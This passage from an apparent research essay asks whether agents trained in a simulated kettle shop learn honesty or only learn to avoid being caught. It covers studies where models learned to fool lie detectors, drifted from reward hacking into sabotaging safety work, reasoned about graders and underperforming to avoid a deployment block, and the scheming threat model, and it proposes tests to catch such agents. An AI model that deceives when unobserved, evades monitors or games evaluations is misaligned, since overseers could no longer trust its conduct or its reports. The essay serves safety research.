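One commenter on the post replied that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes conceded that capable AI monitors might keep an agent from going far wrong, but not that they would stop it from wanting to. He compared the agent to a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and then dreams of going to outer space. By this analogy, a few small violations that went unpunished could make an agent want to commit large ones. Much of the argument depends on this analogy, which leaves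 out the other lessons the agent learns. In a market where customers discover most lies, the agent would have far more experience of honesty being rewarded than of lies going unpunished.

Another commenter raised the same objection to the alternative Byrnes prefers, a reward that also depends on what is happening inside the agent. The commenter argued that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too, and Byrnes partly agreed. If the commenter is right, the objection applies to every imperfect check on an agent's honesty, not only to reputation.

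### Why a habit of honesty might pay better

An agent can profit from lying selectively only if it can tell which lies will go undiscovered. Suppose 100 customers a year return a broken kettle, and the agent can refuse each refund with the false warranty claim. Eighty would discover the lie, and 20 never would. Each refusal gains the shop $30, and each discovery loses it $48 of later trade, as in the earlier example. Lying to everyone leaves the shop $840 worse off than paying every refund, while lying only to the 20 leaves it $600 better off.

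But the agent has to guess which customers those are. If it guesses correctly for a share *a* of each group, its gain over an honest agent is

20*a* × $30 − 80(1 − *a*) × $18,

where $18 is the net loss on a lie that a customer discovers. This is positive only if *a* is above about 0.71. The table also shows what happens if cheated customers write reviews, so that each discovery costs $480 instead of $48.

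| Share of customers guessed correctly | Yearly gain if a discovery costs $48 | Yearly gain if it costs $480 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$216 | −$14,040 |
| 80% | $192 | −$6,720 |
| 90% | $396 | −$3,060 |
| 99% | $580 | $234 |
| 100% | $600 | $600 |

With the larger penalty, an agent that guesses right 90% of the time still earns more by being honest with everyone. Honesty is also easier to learn, because lying to every customer would cost the shop $35,400 a year, a loss that would show up in training almost immediately. By the earlier formula, with the same $2,000 of random variation in the final balance, it would take more than 1,100 runs of each kind to detect the $234 advantage of an agent that guesses right 99% of the time.

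An agent would therefore probably learn to be honest long before it learned the exceptions. By then it might rarely lie, and training cannot reinforce a lie that the agent never tells. The habit could persist even where discovery is impossible, much as some people give a blind customer the correct change without considering whether he would notice. This seems the best reply to the objection.

This argument assumes that the agent is bad at predicting which lies will be discovered. The poor foresight that cost models money in CEO-Bench would favour honesty here, but more capable models will probably predict better and lie more convincingly. And if a customer mentions that she is moving abroad and has thrown away the warranty, almost any model could see that a lie is safer than usual.

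Trainers could add random audits to expose some of the lies that customers miss. If an audit exposed one lie in ten, each exposure would have to cost the agent more than $300 to make a $30 lie unprofitable. But a capable agent might learn to recognise markets that nobody audits.

### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran an experiment with incentives much like those in the kettle shop. They assigned 2 points to a lie that a detector missed, 1 point to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught. In the kettle shop, an undiscovered lie earns $30, a refund earns nothing, and a discovered lie loses $18.

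The researchers built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a true answer and a false answer. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately. The assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and in the false answer the assistant denies it. The detector looked for signs of lying in a language model's internal activity. Its verdicts helped determine which answers simulated raters preferred, and the researchers trained small Llama models on those preferences.

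How often the model lied depended on how many lies the detector caught. GRPO trains a model on the scores of its own answers. With this method, a model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a detector that caught 57% lied in 93%. Under the researchers' scoring, a model that lied without regard to the weaker detector would average only about 0.3 points, compared with 1 point for telling the truth. Lying scored higher than telling the truth because the model had learned to lie in ways that the detector missed.

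Two other conditions kept models more honest. Models trained with DPO, a method that learns from existing pairs of answers and doesn't let the model experiment, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty for drifting away from a largely honest starting model brought the rate of lying close to zero.

This supports both the objection and the reply. Such training can produce evasion, but a model with honest habits may keep them if it doesn't explore much or the detector rarely misses. A simulated year of trading would involve a lot of exploration, so it more closely resembles the GRPO runs. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size among models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what escapes detection, but also expect detectors to improve as models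 grow.

### How cheating and honesty spread

Training on one kind of behaviour can change others, so whether an agent keeps telling lies that go undetected may depend on what else it learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models facts about reward hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning in environments where those hacks worked. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the models learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work.

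A simulated shop that rewarded undiscovered lies might have a similar effect, even if most lies still lost money. The Anthropic researchers also found that they could reduce the spread by changing the training prompts. In a related method called inoculation prompting, trainers tell the model to misbehave during training, and it then misbehaves less when nobody tells it to. Telling a shop agent that lying is allowed in the simulation might limit the spread, but it would defeat the purpose of a simulation meant to teach honesty.

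Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct spreads too. They used a language model to write conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as medicine, law and business. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. The researchers replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the intended trait. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the normal mix alone.

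On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 and the comparison model 0.41. It also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Scores improved significantly on 30 of the 53 tests and declined significantly on three. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

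Some of the gains came from refusing to answer. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the comparison model 13.2%. Among questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. On a test of deception in the model's written reasoning and a test of scheming, the two models scored almost the same once refusals were left out. The evidence that honesty itself generalized is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

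The researchers also used 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which give a model less reason to suspect it is being tested. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, though by only 3.6 points on average.

As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Putting an agent in situations that call for honesty may therefore teach it little unless the reward depends on honesty. In a simulated shop, the reward is profit, and dishonesty reduces profit only if someone discovers it.

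The trait-trained model was also harder to corrupt. After the researchers trained it to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without reinforcement learning. This is relevant to the earlier worry that good habits would not survive later training on ordinary tasks. But Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any reinforcement learning, not only training on these traits, might have produced this resistance.

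### Learning to think about who is checking

Ordinary training can also make a model reason more about how others will judge it. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is outside the scenario given to the model. In one example, a model working on an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for the requirements.

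One stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of answers on alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training environments were alignment tests. Metagaming more broadly also increased, on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. In at least one environment, it increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

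The model seemed to reason about oversight most when it had something to gain. In one version of a scenario, the researchers told it that scoring above a certain level on a test would block its deployment, and in another, that scoring below that level would. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where doing badly on purpose would avoid the block.

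More metagaming did not necessarily mean worse behaviour. In a scenario about falsifying survey answers, the misconduct rate was high throughout, with no clear trend. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's reward-hacking study on this model and found no misconduct, although the model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking in training. The concern is that a model might behave well only where it believes it is being monitored, and misbehave where it thinks nobody keeps records, for example because a customer's data is too sensitive to store.

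Later training does not make clear which motive a model has. In a scenario about falsifying safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7% between that early stage and the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons or had stopped writing down the old ones.

None of these experiments tested reputation, because no partner could learn how the model had treated earlier partners. Training under reputational consequences might well produce more of this kind of reasoning, since an agent that can predict who will find out about a lie can earn more.

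### Goals that reach past the end of the episode

Long episodes raise a separate concern about what goals an agent develops. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He says this would require the model to understand its situation, have goals that extend beyond the training episode, and conclude that earning high reward now will serve those goals.

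Carlsmith argues that even a year-long episode doesn't directly reward goals about what happens after it ends, because a training update can depend only on what happens before the reward arrives. If the simulated year ends on 31 December, nothing that would happen in January can affect the update. Training also discourages an agent from giving up profit in December for gains in January, but an agent with a longer plan can avoid this pressure by earning reward for now.

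Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. An agent that has managed a shop for a year is used to considering and predicting distant consequences, so if it acquired a goal for the more distant future, it would already have many of the skills to pursue it. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a year would extend its concern to the indefinite future more readily than one trained to care about five minutes. He admits he can't easily justify this.

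The final reward for goodwill makes the problem harder, because it is based on an estimate of trade after the episode ends. Carlsmith discusses rewards of this general type, in which trainers judge whether present conduct will have good long-term results. If the method works as intended, the agent will care about results beyond the episode. But the trainers' judgements are less precise than real consequences would be, so they may not notice which long-term goal they have instilled. An agent that wants customers to receive good service next year could earn the same goodwill reward as one that wants the shop to keep growing by any means.

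A reputation that extends past the end of training could discourage an agent from cheating in the last week, but it could also teach the agent to treat good conduct as a means to some later aim.

### Four tests

An honest agent and one that only avoids detection behave alike whenever lies are likely to be discovered. Researchers could tell them apart by giving the same agent two versions of a request that differ only in whether a lie would have consequences, much as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did with the two deployment rules. In both versions, telling the truth should cost the shop a sale or a refund, so that the agent has a reason to lie.

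| Test | Version in which a lie is safe | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Final round | The shop closes for good tonight | The shop stays open |
| A lie no one can discover | Only the agent will ever see the record that contradicts it | The customer will receive the record next week |
| New identity | The sale goes through an account that disappears afterwards | The sale goes through the shop's usual account |
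| Powerless partner | The customer can't leave, complain or write a review | The customer can do all three |

An honest agent would lie equally rarely in both versions, while one that only avoids detection would lie more when lying was safe. The tests need much less data than training on the shop's balance, because researchers can count lies directly. To tell a lying rate of 2% from one of 10%, with the same statistical standards as before, they would need about 135 requests of each kind.

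Each test can mislead. Good conduct in the final round is weak evidence of honesty on its own. Researchers must make clear to the agent that there is no goodwill payment, because otherwise even a selfish agent has a reason to behave well. Even then, an agent with goals beyond the episode might behave well because it wants the trainers to deploy it.

The new account must close after one sale, because a newcomer who plans to stay has a reason to build a reputation. Researchers could also offer an agent with a bad record the chance to start again, to see whether it tries to escape that record. When the customer is powerless, they should count the agent's false statements rather than its refunds, because openly refusing a refund is not a lie.

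The most direct way to test the objection is to give the agent chances to tell lies that no customer could discover. But the researchers can always read the conversation, and an agent that realises this may tell the truth because of it. It would help to vary the risk by telling the agent that the customer has a 90%, 50%, 10% or 0% chance of seeing the record. If lying increases steadily as the risk falls, the agent is probably weighing its chances of being caught. If lying is equally rare at every level, the agent either has a general habit of honesty or suspects that someone else is watching.

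So failing these tests would be more informative than passing them. To check whether any honesty came from reputation, researchers should also run the tests on the model before training and on the comparison group described earlier, whose customers read a random shop's reviews.

The tests should not be used for training. If trainers penalised every lie they caught this way, the agent might become honest in such situations, or it might only learn to recognise the tests. Byrnes makes the same point about staged temptations in general. He recommends them as a check on an AI, but not as the main way to make it trustworthy.
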